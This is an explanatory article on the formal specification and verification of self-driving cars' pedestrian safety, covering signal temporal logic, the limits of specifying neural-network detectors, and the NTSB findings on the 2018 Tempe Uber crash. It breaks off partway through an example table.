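# Formally specifying that a self-driving car will not drive into pedestrians

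## What a formal specification is, and what the sentence about pedestrians leaves open

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do, exact enough that each possible run of the system either satisfies or violates it. Engineers write such statements so that software can check a design against them. The practice was first developed for computer chips, programs and communication protocols, where the things to describe (a register, a message, a counter) already have exact definitions. A self-driving car is harder to specify because much of its software consists of neural networks that learned their behaviour from examples, and because it shares the road with people whose movements engineers don't control.

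Most people would probably put "The car will not drive into pedestrians" first among the requirements for a self-driving car, but a checking tool cannot use the sentence as it stands. Somebody has to decide whom and what the words cover, how to measure them, and in which surroundings the requirement applies. A car that passes under one set of decisions can fail under another.

### System, environment and property

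Formal verification takes three inputs, labelled S, E and Φ in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues). S is the system under verification, E is a model of its environment, and Φ is the property that S must satisfy when the two run together. The verification tool returns "yes" with a proof, or "no" with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. For the pedestrian sentence, S is the ego vehicle (the car under study), E is the road and everyone on it, and Φ is the sentence translated into mathematics.

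A "yes" applies only to the S and E that were checked. If E allows people only on pavements and marked crossings, a "yes" doesn't cover a child who runs out between parked cars. But if E lets a person appear anywhere at any moment, no moving car can satisfy Φ, because someone can always step out closer than the braking distance. The modeller has to choose where people may come from and how fast, and that choice is as much a part of the guarantee as Φ is. The guarantee also depends on S, so it may not hold for a car whose tyres are more worn than the model assumes.

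It is difficult to prove that a system meets its specification. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied an automatic emergency brake that relies on a camera and a neural network. A single colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values. They did not expect to prove such systems correct, so they searched for counterexamples instead. This is called falsification, and a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the system is correct.

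### From sensor data to brakes

Driving software is usually a chain of separate programs. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the published design of an open-source driving system, has the typical stages. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Localization works out where the car is on a stored map. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, tracks each one and predicts where it will go (many descriptions treat prediction as a separate stage). Planning picks a route and a trajectory, and control issues the commands that keep the car on that trajectory.

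Some cars use single-network driving, which replaces most of this chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to the controls. This makes specification harder because there may be no list of objects for a formula to refer to. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a mismatch between the quantities in existing specification languages, such as positions and speeds, and the internal representations of learned systems.

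Even with the full chain, the car acts on an estimate. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop out in four steps:

- The sensor produces an observation from the true state of the world and from chance features of the surroundings.
- Perception computes an estimated state from the observation.
- The controller chooses an action from the estimated state alone.
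- Physics produces the next true state from the current true state and the action.

Suppose a woman is standing 12 m ahead of the car, but its perception system estimates that she is 20 m away. The controller uses the estimate and doesn't brake, and an instant later she is 11 m away. Because an error in the estimate can affect the real distance in this way, Peper and colleagues treat a run as a pair of histories, one true and one estimated.

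The distance in Φ can be either the car's estimate or the true distance, called the ground truth. If it is the estimate, a car that never detects anybody satisfies Φ even when it hits someone. The true distance is the one that matters to the pedestrian, but a car on an ordinary road records only its own estimates. Engineers know the true distance in a simulator, where they place every object themselves, and know it approximately on an instrumented test track. Anywhere else, a claim about the true distance needs a second claim about how much the estimates can differ from it.

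### Signal temporal logic and its margins

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Its two most useful operators are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F, and either can carry a time limit. The formula

G (distance > 2 m)

is true of a run if the distance stays above two metres from beginning to end. F (distance > 2 m) is true if the distance exceeds two metres at least once.

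STL also assigns each run a number, called the robustness value. If the formula requires a quantity to be at least c, the value is the quantity minus c, according to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), "always" takes the smallest value over the run and "eventually" takes the largest. The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative, but a result of zero could mean either.

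If three readings of the distance to a pedestrian are 12, 6 and 3 m, they score 10, 4 and 1 against the two-metre limit. "Always above 2 m" takes the lowest of these scores, +1. A fourth reading of 1.5 m would lower the score for the whole run to −0.5. "Eventually above 2 m" takes the highest score, which is +10 with or without the fourth reading.

A run that scores +1 would still pass if every distance reading were wrong by anything less than a metre, so the margin can absorb some perception error. But the score covers only the sampled moments. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, and its closest approach may fall between two samples. The score also doesn't reflect anything the formula leaves out, such as speed. A car that passes 1.5 m from a pedestrian scores −0.5 whether it is moving at walking pace or at 60 km/h.

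### The words of the sentence

The word "pedestrian" leaves open whether someone pushing a bicycle, using a wheelchair, or lying in the road counts. California law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), defines a pedestrian as a person on foot or on a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. It also includes anyone in a self-propelled wheelchair who could not otherwise get about as a pedestrian because of a physical disability, but no camera can establish whether someone meets that condition.

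The rules for labelling training and test images matter more to the car's software, and they differ on who counts as a pedestrian. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has its annotators label a person pushing a bike as a pedestrian and leave the bike out of the label, according to guidelines reprinted in *CorrMem* (2026). *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) also counts that person as a pedestrian, because its test is whether at least one foot is on the ground. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a dataset of lidar scans, labels anyone standing within arm's reach of a bicycle as a bicyclist. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) labels a wheelchair user as a "rider", while the detection task of *nuScenes* (2020) has no class for wheelchair users, so a detector could presumably miss all of them without lowering its score. *CVPR19 Tracking and Detection Challenge* (2019), a benchmark for tracking people in crowded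 video, neither rewards nor penalises an algorithm for tracking people who are sitting or lying down.

These rules have sensible purposes, mostly fair scoring, and nobody wrote them to define whom a car may hit. But they show that a dataset's "ground truth" is a set of human judgements about images. Waymo's annotators skip an object if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian, so the labels can omit a person who was in the road.

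A broader category removes most of the borderline cases. The US road regulator, NHTSA, defines a "vulnerable road user" in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as anyone who is not an occupant of a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. The woman with the bicycle, the wheelchair user and the man lying in the road all qualify. So does a motorcyclist at motorway speed, so a single Φ for the whole category would have to fit very different kinds of movement. Whichever definition is chosen, nobody knows how to write it as a formula over pixels.

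**"Drive into"** leaves open whether any contact counts, at any speed, whoever moved. NHTSA's order requiring makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, with no minimum speed and no test of fault. Under this definition, a pedestrian who stumbles against a stationary robotaxi and bruises a hand is in a crash with it, but a car that brushes someone's coat at low speed and does no harm is not in a crash. A vehicle is also involved in a crash if its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's impact. This breadth suits a regulator looking for defects, but as Φ the definition would fail a blameless car for what other people did, and it would allow some contact that most pedestrians would object to.

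**"Will not"**, read strictly, means never. Dreossi and colleagues use that reading when they define a model as satisfying a formula only if every one of its simulated runs does. A quantitative specification instead grades behaviour by degree or probability. Peper and colleagues, for example, compute an upper limit, β, on the chance that a run breaks the safety property. If a run is one trip, a β of one in a million allows for ten violations over ten million trips. The figure means little until someone specifies whether a run is a trip, an hour or a single encounter with a pedestrian.

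Their guarantee also includes the probability that a model built from data in one environment still fits the environment where the system now operates. A low β from sunny streets is less reliable in snow, and this second probability reflects that. They tried the method on two problems far simpler than driving on a city street: a synthetic waypoint-following task and "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which a simulated car has to rock its way up a hill.

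The sentence about pedestrians doesn't specify any operating conditions, although every real driving system has some. These are usually called the operational design domain (ODD), which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering society SAE, defines as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the system. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle meant for one defined area, in daylight only, at no more than 25 mph.

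An ODD narrows E but does not complete it. "Daylight, below 25 mph", for example, does not specify how suddenly a pedestrian may step off the kerb. An ODD also turns the sentence into a conditional: if the car is inside its domain, it will not drive into pedestrians. If fog takes the car outside its domain, the conditional is true whatever the car does. To cover this gap, guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either on its own or by handing control to a human driver.

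### The parked car

Seshia and colleagues give an STL formula for an emergency brake that comes close to the pedestrian sentence:

G [car moving ⇒ distance to object > Δ]

The formula requires that whenever the car is moving, the distance between it and any object around it is greater than some safe minimum Δ. Without the condition that the car is moving, a car waiting at a crossing would violate it as soon as somebody walked within Δ of the car.

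A car that never moves satisfies the formula "if the car is moving, it is at least Δ from every pedestrian". In signal temporal logic (STL), a positive score means that a formula is satisfied. "Not" flips the sign of a score, "or" takes the larger of two scores, and "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Let "moving" mean faster than 0.1 m/s, and let Δ be 2 m. If someone is leaning on the bonnet of a parked car, "not moving" scores +0.1 and the distance condition scores −2. The larger score is +0.1, so the car satisfies the formula for as long as it stays parked. A parked car also satisfies the plain sentence about pedestrians. Even a car that does move may have an excellent record with pedestrians and still be useless as transport, if it brakes to a halt for every plastic bag and endangers the driver behind it.

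The specification therefore also needs a requirement to make progress, alongside the requirement not to hit anyone. STL can express this with "eventually", for example by requiring the car to come within 50 m of its destination within 30 minutes. A car that stays parked 3 km away misses that target by 2,950 m. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, so the parked car also fails the combined formula. But a shortfall of 2,950 m along the route outweighs any margin of a metre or two around a pedestrian unless somebody rescales the scores.

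With the time limit, no behaviour of the car satisfies both requirements if a crowd fills the crossing for 40 minutes. Either E has to exclude such crowds, or the specification has to include a rule for which requirement takes priority.

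## Trying to specify the pedestrian detector itself

The most direct way to make "the car will not drive into pedestrians" exact is to specify the pedestrian detector. The detector takes in an array of pixels and reports whether it shows a pedestrian and, usually, where. If engineers could define mathematically which arrays show a pedestrian, a tool could check the detector against that definition, and the planner could rely on the detector's list of pedestrians.

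### Rules for recognising a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined which software requirements in ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, still make sense for a component that learned from examples. The first obstacle they name is the missing specification. They say there is evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people need examples for the rest.

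They give two rules to show how far one can get. The first is a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, which is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, in a standing posture. The second is a necessary condition, which is being less than 8 feet tall. They claim only that the rules hold with high likelihood, and a mannequin on the pavement is a counterexample to the first. The rules also don't classify anything under 8 feet tall that doesn't fit the first description, so they can't distinguish a wheelchair user, a man with one arm or a woman whose head is behind a road sign from a dog or a litter bin.

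It is easy enough to turn the first rule into a formula. In first-order logic, a standard notation for statements about objects and their properties, its core looks like this:

Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h)

The letters stand for parts of the image, and ∧ means "and". To evaluate the formula on a picture, a program has to identify which pixels make up a leg, and nobody can define a leg in pixels either. Long coats hide legs, and trousers on a washing line look like them. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The formula replaces one word that nobody can specify with four others that nobody can specify. Defining "leg" in terms of "knee" and "foot" would leave the same problem with those words.

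They suggest a specification language closer to the image. A deformable part model, for example, describes a body as a flexible arrangement of parts. A person can inspect this description, and a program can match it against pixels. But engineers still train part of such a model on examples, so its connection to pixels comes from data.

Another suggestion is to specify obstacles instead of pedestrians where possible. Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precise enough for ordinary programming with lidar and radar. A car that avoids every obstacle avoids every pedestrian, but it also brakes for plastic bags. The car still needs to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles when it can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, and when it predicts movement, since a person, unlike a litter bin, may change direction at any moment.

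### Examples in place of a specification

Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot serve as the specification, because a specification applies to a potentially infinite set of inputs, including pictures that nobody has taken yet. A million labelled pictures may show what a pedestrian is better than any formula, but a training set gives the right answer only for the pictures it contains. Those pictures are also not guaranteed to be representative, since dangerous scenes are rare on the road and therefore in the data, and the streets may change after the collection ends.

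Testing a network on its training pictures shows little, because training fits the network to those pictures. Engineers therefore set other pictures aside for testing. This gives a useful estimate of how often the network errs on similar pictures, but the estimate is an average and doesn't rule out any particular failure. It is also only as accurate as the labels, which may leave out wheelchair users.

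Salay and Czarnecki still use data, but they propose pairing it with the strongest partial specification that engineers can write. They also propose requirements on the dataset, which should cover the range of possible inputs and include more examples where an error would be more dangerous. The partial specification and the dataset requirements can both be checked, but together they still don't define what a pedestrian is.

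Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify how much of normal safety practice depends on having a complete specification. ISO 26262 lists methods for verification (such as inspections and walkthroughs) and for testing, and grades how strongly it recommends each one at four levels of risk. They gave a recommended method a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one a weight of 2. For each risk level, they divided the weight of the methods that remain usable without a specification by the weight of all the methods, then averaged over the four levels. The result was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

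So about half of the recommendation weight remains, which is not necessarily half of the methods. If three methods had weights of 2, 2 and 1 and engineers lost one of the heavier ones, the score would be 0.60 although two thirds of the methods remained. The scores also depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of which methods still apply. They assume that engineers can understand the implementation, which is mostly not true of a neural network. In the reverse case, with a specification but an unreadable implementation, the scores were 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. Salay and Czarnecki give no scores for a component that lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, as pedestrian detectors usually do. Its scores can't be higher than the lower of the two cases, so at most 0.26 of the weight would remain for verification and 0.52 for testing.

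### Specifying the detector through a simulator

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) starts from almost the same sentence as this reference, that a self-driving car should not run over pedestrians. It splits this into two requirements, that the car detects all pedestrians and that it avoids all detected pedestrians. If both hold, the car runs over nobody. The second requirement is about positions and speeds, which are well suited to mathematics. The first has to begin with something like "for any image containing pedestrians", and *CAMUS* identifies two things in it that nobody can write down.

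A formal specification of the detector has to define the set of images it covers and the property that the detector's answer should have. Any grid of colour values is an image, but almost all such grids are noise, and no formula picks out those that show a street with people in it. The property is also hard to define, because a formula for whether the detector found everybody in an image needs to specify who is in the image and where. A procedure that could extract this from the pixels without error would be the perfect detector that engineers are trying to build.

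Their way out is to let a simulator draw the images. A simulator starts from a list of settings, s, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions, the weather and the shape of the road. It turns them into an image, g(s), and the network f gives its answer, f(g(s)). The requirement becomes:

for all settings s: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

Φ no longer has to specify how to find pedestrians in the pixels, because s already lists them. If s places one woman 12 m ahead in the rain, Φ could require the network to report one pedestrian at 12 m, give or take half a metre, so 11.7 m would pass and 20 m would fail. Because the formula covers all settings, it also covers images the simulator has never drawn, which no finite test set can do.

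The network doesn't have to recover every setting. Φ can omit cloud shapes and shop signs, for example, if the planner doesn't need them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also want to separate the perception network from the part that decides what to do, so that engineers could prove the perception requirement once and re-prove only the decision-making part when the car moves to a country with different traffic rules. They concede that this looks like a step back from using a single network to drive.

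The 2019 version of *CAMUS* had no results, but the 2020 conference version, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, reports an experiment on images of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 black or white pixels. A white pixel was an obstacle, the bottom half of the image was the danger zone, and a small network had to answer "change direction" if at least one obstacle lay in that zone. They translated the network and the requirement into logical formulas and gave them to four solvers, general-purpose programs that search for values that make a formula true. The solvers looked for an image on which the network missed an obstacle in the danger zone. A solver that establishes that no such image exists has proved that the network meets the requirement.

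One solver, z3, completed the proof at every size. It took 0.04 seconds for the 3 × 3 images, 30 seconds for 5 × 5 and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. Another, CVC4, completed it for the two smaller sizes, and the other two proved nothing, mostly because they reached the one-hour limit. The researchers counted 19,650 possible 7 × 7 images and used at most 1,000 of them for training and testing, so the network also got unseen images right. But a program could have checked this by running the network on every image. A proof becomes valuable when there are too many images for that, but z3's running times are discouraging for larger images. A 7 × 7 image has 49 values, whereas the camera image that Dreossi and colleagues considered has 1.8 million.

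CEA List, the French research institute that did part of the work, said the next stage was a full-scale system (CEA List, 2020). The project's undated web page, *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists larger images as "in progress".

Another difficulty is that a proof of this kind covers only the pedestrians that the simulator can draw. If the simulator has no umbrellas, the proof doesn't apply to a man under an umbrella, and if its people look like dolls, the network may have learned to detect dolls rather than people. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the simulated images must be realistic and varied enough to represent the cases the network will meet. They can't turn this requirement into a formula, because that would take a description of all plausible street images, which is what they lacked in the first place. The simulator therefore supplies a definition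 of "pedestrian", but whether that definition fits real pedestrians has to be tested by experiment rather than proved. The simulator also has to be written as a formula. This was trivial for black and white squares, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues left anything more realistic to future work.

A newer approach uses a neural network as the simulator. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that involve two networks. The first receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. The second estimates the distance from the picture. The verification tool has to show that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network. This is the CAMUS formula in a form that existing tools accept, with pictures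 of up to 64 × 64 pixels. However, each task covers only a small range of distances and surroundings. The first network also learned to draw from examples, so somebody still has to establish that a vehicle it draws at 12 m looks like a real one at 12 m.

### Small changes to a single image

Much of the published work on verifying image networks concerns a different property, local robustness. It takes one particular image, x₀, and a small number, ε. A classifier C is locally robust at x₀ if

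C(x₀ + δ) = C(x₀) for every change δ of size at most ε

If size means the largest change to any one pixel value and ε is 1/255 of the brightness scale, each value may move up or down by one step out of 255. The network must give the same answer for every resulting image.

Verification tools can work with this property because it is precise. The set of images is a box around x₀, with an exact lower and upper limit for each pixel value. The property compares two outputs of the same network, so it needs no definition of a pedestrian.

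For the same reason, local robustness doesn't show that the detector finds every pedestrian. If a network misses the woman in x₀ and is locally robust there, it also misses her in every image in the box. A proof for one image doesn't cover a picture taken a second later, when she has taken a step and thousands of pixel values have changed by far more than 1/255.

Proving local robustness at many images doesn't prove it for all images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a global version, in which any two images within ε of each other must get the same label, and call it intractable to verify. It would also be a bad requirement if it applied to every possible grid of pixels. A long series of changes, each smaller than ε, can turn a picture of an empty road into a picture of a child on the road, and a network that met the requirement would have to give both pictures the same label.

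Even the local property is hard to prove for networks of realistic size. Ladner and colleagues write that the verification of neural networks "remains an open problem", and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had used the same words a year earlier. The tasks in the 2026 competition give an idea of the scale:

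| Network | Parameters | What the tool has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer after changes of up to 1/255 per value, on 32 × 32 images |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same answer after small changes, on images of up to 64 × 64 |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

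A network appears in this list because somebody posed the problem, whether or not a tool solved it, so the 138 million is not a record for verified networks. Verifying a network against changes to a single pixel is also a much smaller problem than verifying it against changes to all of them. The vision transformers are probably more informative. They were built with fewer layers and other components because such networks are difficult to verify, and they are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16. They classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, so a proof of robustness would often show that the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

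The tasks also include a simplified version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. A detector is closer to what a car needs than a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. Some tools can handle larger networks by giving up certainty. For example, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a method for this that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Requirements based on human vision

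For a car, the changes that matter include fog, glare, frost on the lens and poor camera focus. Semantic robustness requires that such meaningful changes not change the detector's output, even if they alter every pixel. Salay and Czarnecki include it among their partial specifications as an "invariant". For example, adding snow to a picture must not change whether the network finds a pedestrian in it. But enough snow turns the picture white, and then nobody could find the pedestrian, so the requirement needs a limit that the definition of an invariant doesn't provide.

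*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human perception. If a change to an image doesn't affect what people see in it, it shouldn't affect the network's output. The paper scores very different kinds of change on a common scale. A change scores 0 if people can't see it or if it improves the picture. Otherwise, its score is 1 minus an existing measure of how much visual information survives. One brightened picture scored 0.51 and a badly blurred one 0.985. The settings of an image editor wouldn't work as a common scale, because extra brightness can reveal an object in a dark picture and hide it in a bright one.

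Hu and colleagues chose eight changes that correspond to entries in a checklist of hazards for computer vision, including frost, blur, noise and loss of contrast. They then showed pictures to about 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and participants had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, and five people judged each version. For each kind of change, the researchers looked for the point on the scale where people began to do significantly worse.

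This gives two requirements for each kind of change, each applying up to its own limit on how much the picture is altered. The first is that the network must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. The second, which can be checked without labels, is that its answers on altered pictures must match its answers on the originals as consistently as they do when the change is barely visible. For artificial frost on ordinary photographs, the limits were 0.84 for the first requirement and 0.91 for the second.

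Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many of the shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a standard classifier, was right on 99.57% of the original photographs and 99.07% of the frosted ones. But on a set of much smaller, blurrier pictures, the worst classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Testing for consistency also revealed problems that the accuracy figures did not. One classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for giving the same answers as it did before compression.

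No classifier passed, partly because the test is strict. A classifier passes only if its estimated shortfall, plus a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, is zero or less. For ResNet50 and random noise, the shortfall was 0.0045 and the standard deviation was 0.0061, so the total was about 0.0145. With that standard deviation, a classifier with an estimated shortfall of zero would also have failed. Several classifiers did slightly better than the consistency target on some of the changes, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that their requirements are achievable.

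These specifications are quantitative because they concern average performance over a population of images, and Hu and colleagues check them by sampling. A good average can hide a group of people whom the network misses whenever there is frost. The specifications also measure the network against its own performance on the original images. In Hu and colleagues' example of the accuracy requirement, ResNet50 passes by getting one of three original pictures and one third of the brightened ones right. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" would pass too, because its answer never changes. These specifications therefore need to be paired with a minimum detection rate, which engineers can derive from the car's braking requirements.

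Hu and colleagues raise several objections to their own work. Human performance may seem too hard a standard for machines, but the researchers keep it to make the comparison fair. They suggest that training on suitably altered pictures might be enough to reach it, though they hadn't tried this. They treated every strength of frost or blur as equally likely, which is wrong for most places. They tested only one task, telling cars from other things, so the limits for pedestrians are unknown. Somebody would have to repeat the experiment with people for each new task, and also for each new kind of image, since the limit for frost was 0.61 on the small, blurry pictures instead of 0.84.

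The human standard may also be too low for this purpose. Most drivers have more than a fifth of a second to look, and people given longer would presumably tolerate stronger changes. The rule also requires nothing where people can't see at all. A driver may fail to notice someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, but a car with lidar should still detect them, because lidar supplies its own light.

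Hu and colleagues dropped the entries about time from the hazard checklist, because a change to a single image can't represent them. Their requirements therefore apply to one image at a time, but a car's detector processes dozens of images of the same person before the car reaches her.

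## The 2018 Tempe death and requirements on perception over time

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and with each change it stopped using its record of where she had been. A requirement on single images doesn't cover this kind of failure, which involves inconsistency between the outputs for successive images.

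The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

### From detection to impact

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was walking from the central reservation, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb, where there was no crosswalk. She was about 107 m away when the radar first detected her.

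Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It then predicted each object's path from the usual goal of its class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already found it. For example, the usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to drive along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier history.

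| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
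| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

At 4.2 seconds the class changed from "other" to "vehicle", which left Herzberg without a history, so the software predicted that she would stand still. By 3.9 seconds she had a short history as a vehicle, and the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane like a car. It made the same two predictions after reclassifying her as a bicycle. Neither prediction fit a person walking across the road, and both placed her outside the car's path.

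At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. The software classed her as "other" again, treated her as stationary, and planned to steer around her to the right, although she was walking in that direction. At 1.2 seconds this plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the driver took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this "action suppression" to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the driver when the second began. When the second ended, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and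 planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping at 7 m/s² takes nearly 27 m even if the brakes reach that deceleration at once, and under Uber's second limit they could need 1.4 seconds to reach it. Within those limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed but could not have stopped the car in time. At 2.6 seconds, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within the same limits. If the software had predicted her path correctly even then, the car could have stopped before reaching her.

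### Perception errors and missing requirements

The perception software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it didn't keep any other classification for long. The NTSB links the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the fact that she wasn't at a crosswalk, because the design didn't account for jaywalking. But by the NTSB's own description, the software could recognise a pedestrian anywhere, and the crosswalk rule governed the goals it assigned to pedestrians. The rule therefore explains the error in her predicted path better than the misclassification. Datasets also differ in how they label someone pushing a bicycle.

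Most of the other failures followed from the design. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's observed velocity, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. Discarding the history, waiting one second and not braking to soften an impact were all intended, so a tool that checked the software against its designers' intentions would not have flagged them.

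Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers, and its training course prepared them for such encounters. Uber had thus required its drivers, but not its software, to cope with people crossing away from crosswalks.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

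The remaining safeguard was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the automated driving system.

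The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two safety drivers per car to one, while other companies, including GM's Cruise, used two.

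In formal verification terms, Uber's design relied on an environment assumption that a human would take over whenever the software withheld braking. A proof that the car was safe under that assumption would not have applied to this trip. The NTSB noted that research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so the assumption was doubtful even for a driver without a phone.

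After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and brake in an emergency without the one-second wait. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software. It reported that the newer software classified Herzberg correctly at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, after its engineers had studied the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some changes before the crash.

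Uber made the planner less dependent on stable classes by keeping the history. The other option is to require the classes to be stable.

### A formula for consistency

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a requirement on perception over time. A newly detected object must receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. Checking this requires neither a definition of a pedestrian nor the ground truth, because the check compares the software's output with its own earlier output. A car can therefore run the check on an ordinary road.

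Signal temporal logic (STL) isn't well suited to this requirement. It works on a fixed set of signals, such as one distance and one speed, whereas perception produces a list of objects whose length changes from frame to frame. Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to deal with such lists. Each entry has an identifier, which the tracking software should keep attached to the same object, together with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. TQTL adds two devices to the usual "always" and "eventually":

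- A formula can refer to "every object in this frame" (∀) or "some object in this frame" (∃), however many there are.
- A formula can freeze a frame or a time, which means storing it under a name so that a later part of the formula can refer back to it.

With these, the requirement that an object detected with high confidence must not change class or vanish within the next two frames becomes:

G ∀i@x [ P(i) > 0.8 ⇒ G ( 1 ≤ n − x ≤ 2 ⇒ ∃j ( j = i ∧ C(j) = C(i) ) ) ]

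"∀i@x" takes each object i in the current frame and stores the frame's number as x. P(i) and C(i) are the object's confidence and class in that frame. The second G covers the later frames, and n is the number of the frame being checked, so n − x is the number of frames since frame x. In each of the next two frames, some object j must have the same identifier and class as i had in frame x.

Here is an invented recording of five frames, with one parked car and one person pushing a bicycle:

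| Frame | Object 4 | Object 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car, 0.95 | Bicycle, 0.85 |
| 1 | Car, 0.96 | Bicycle, 0.90 |
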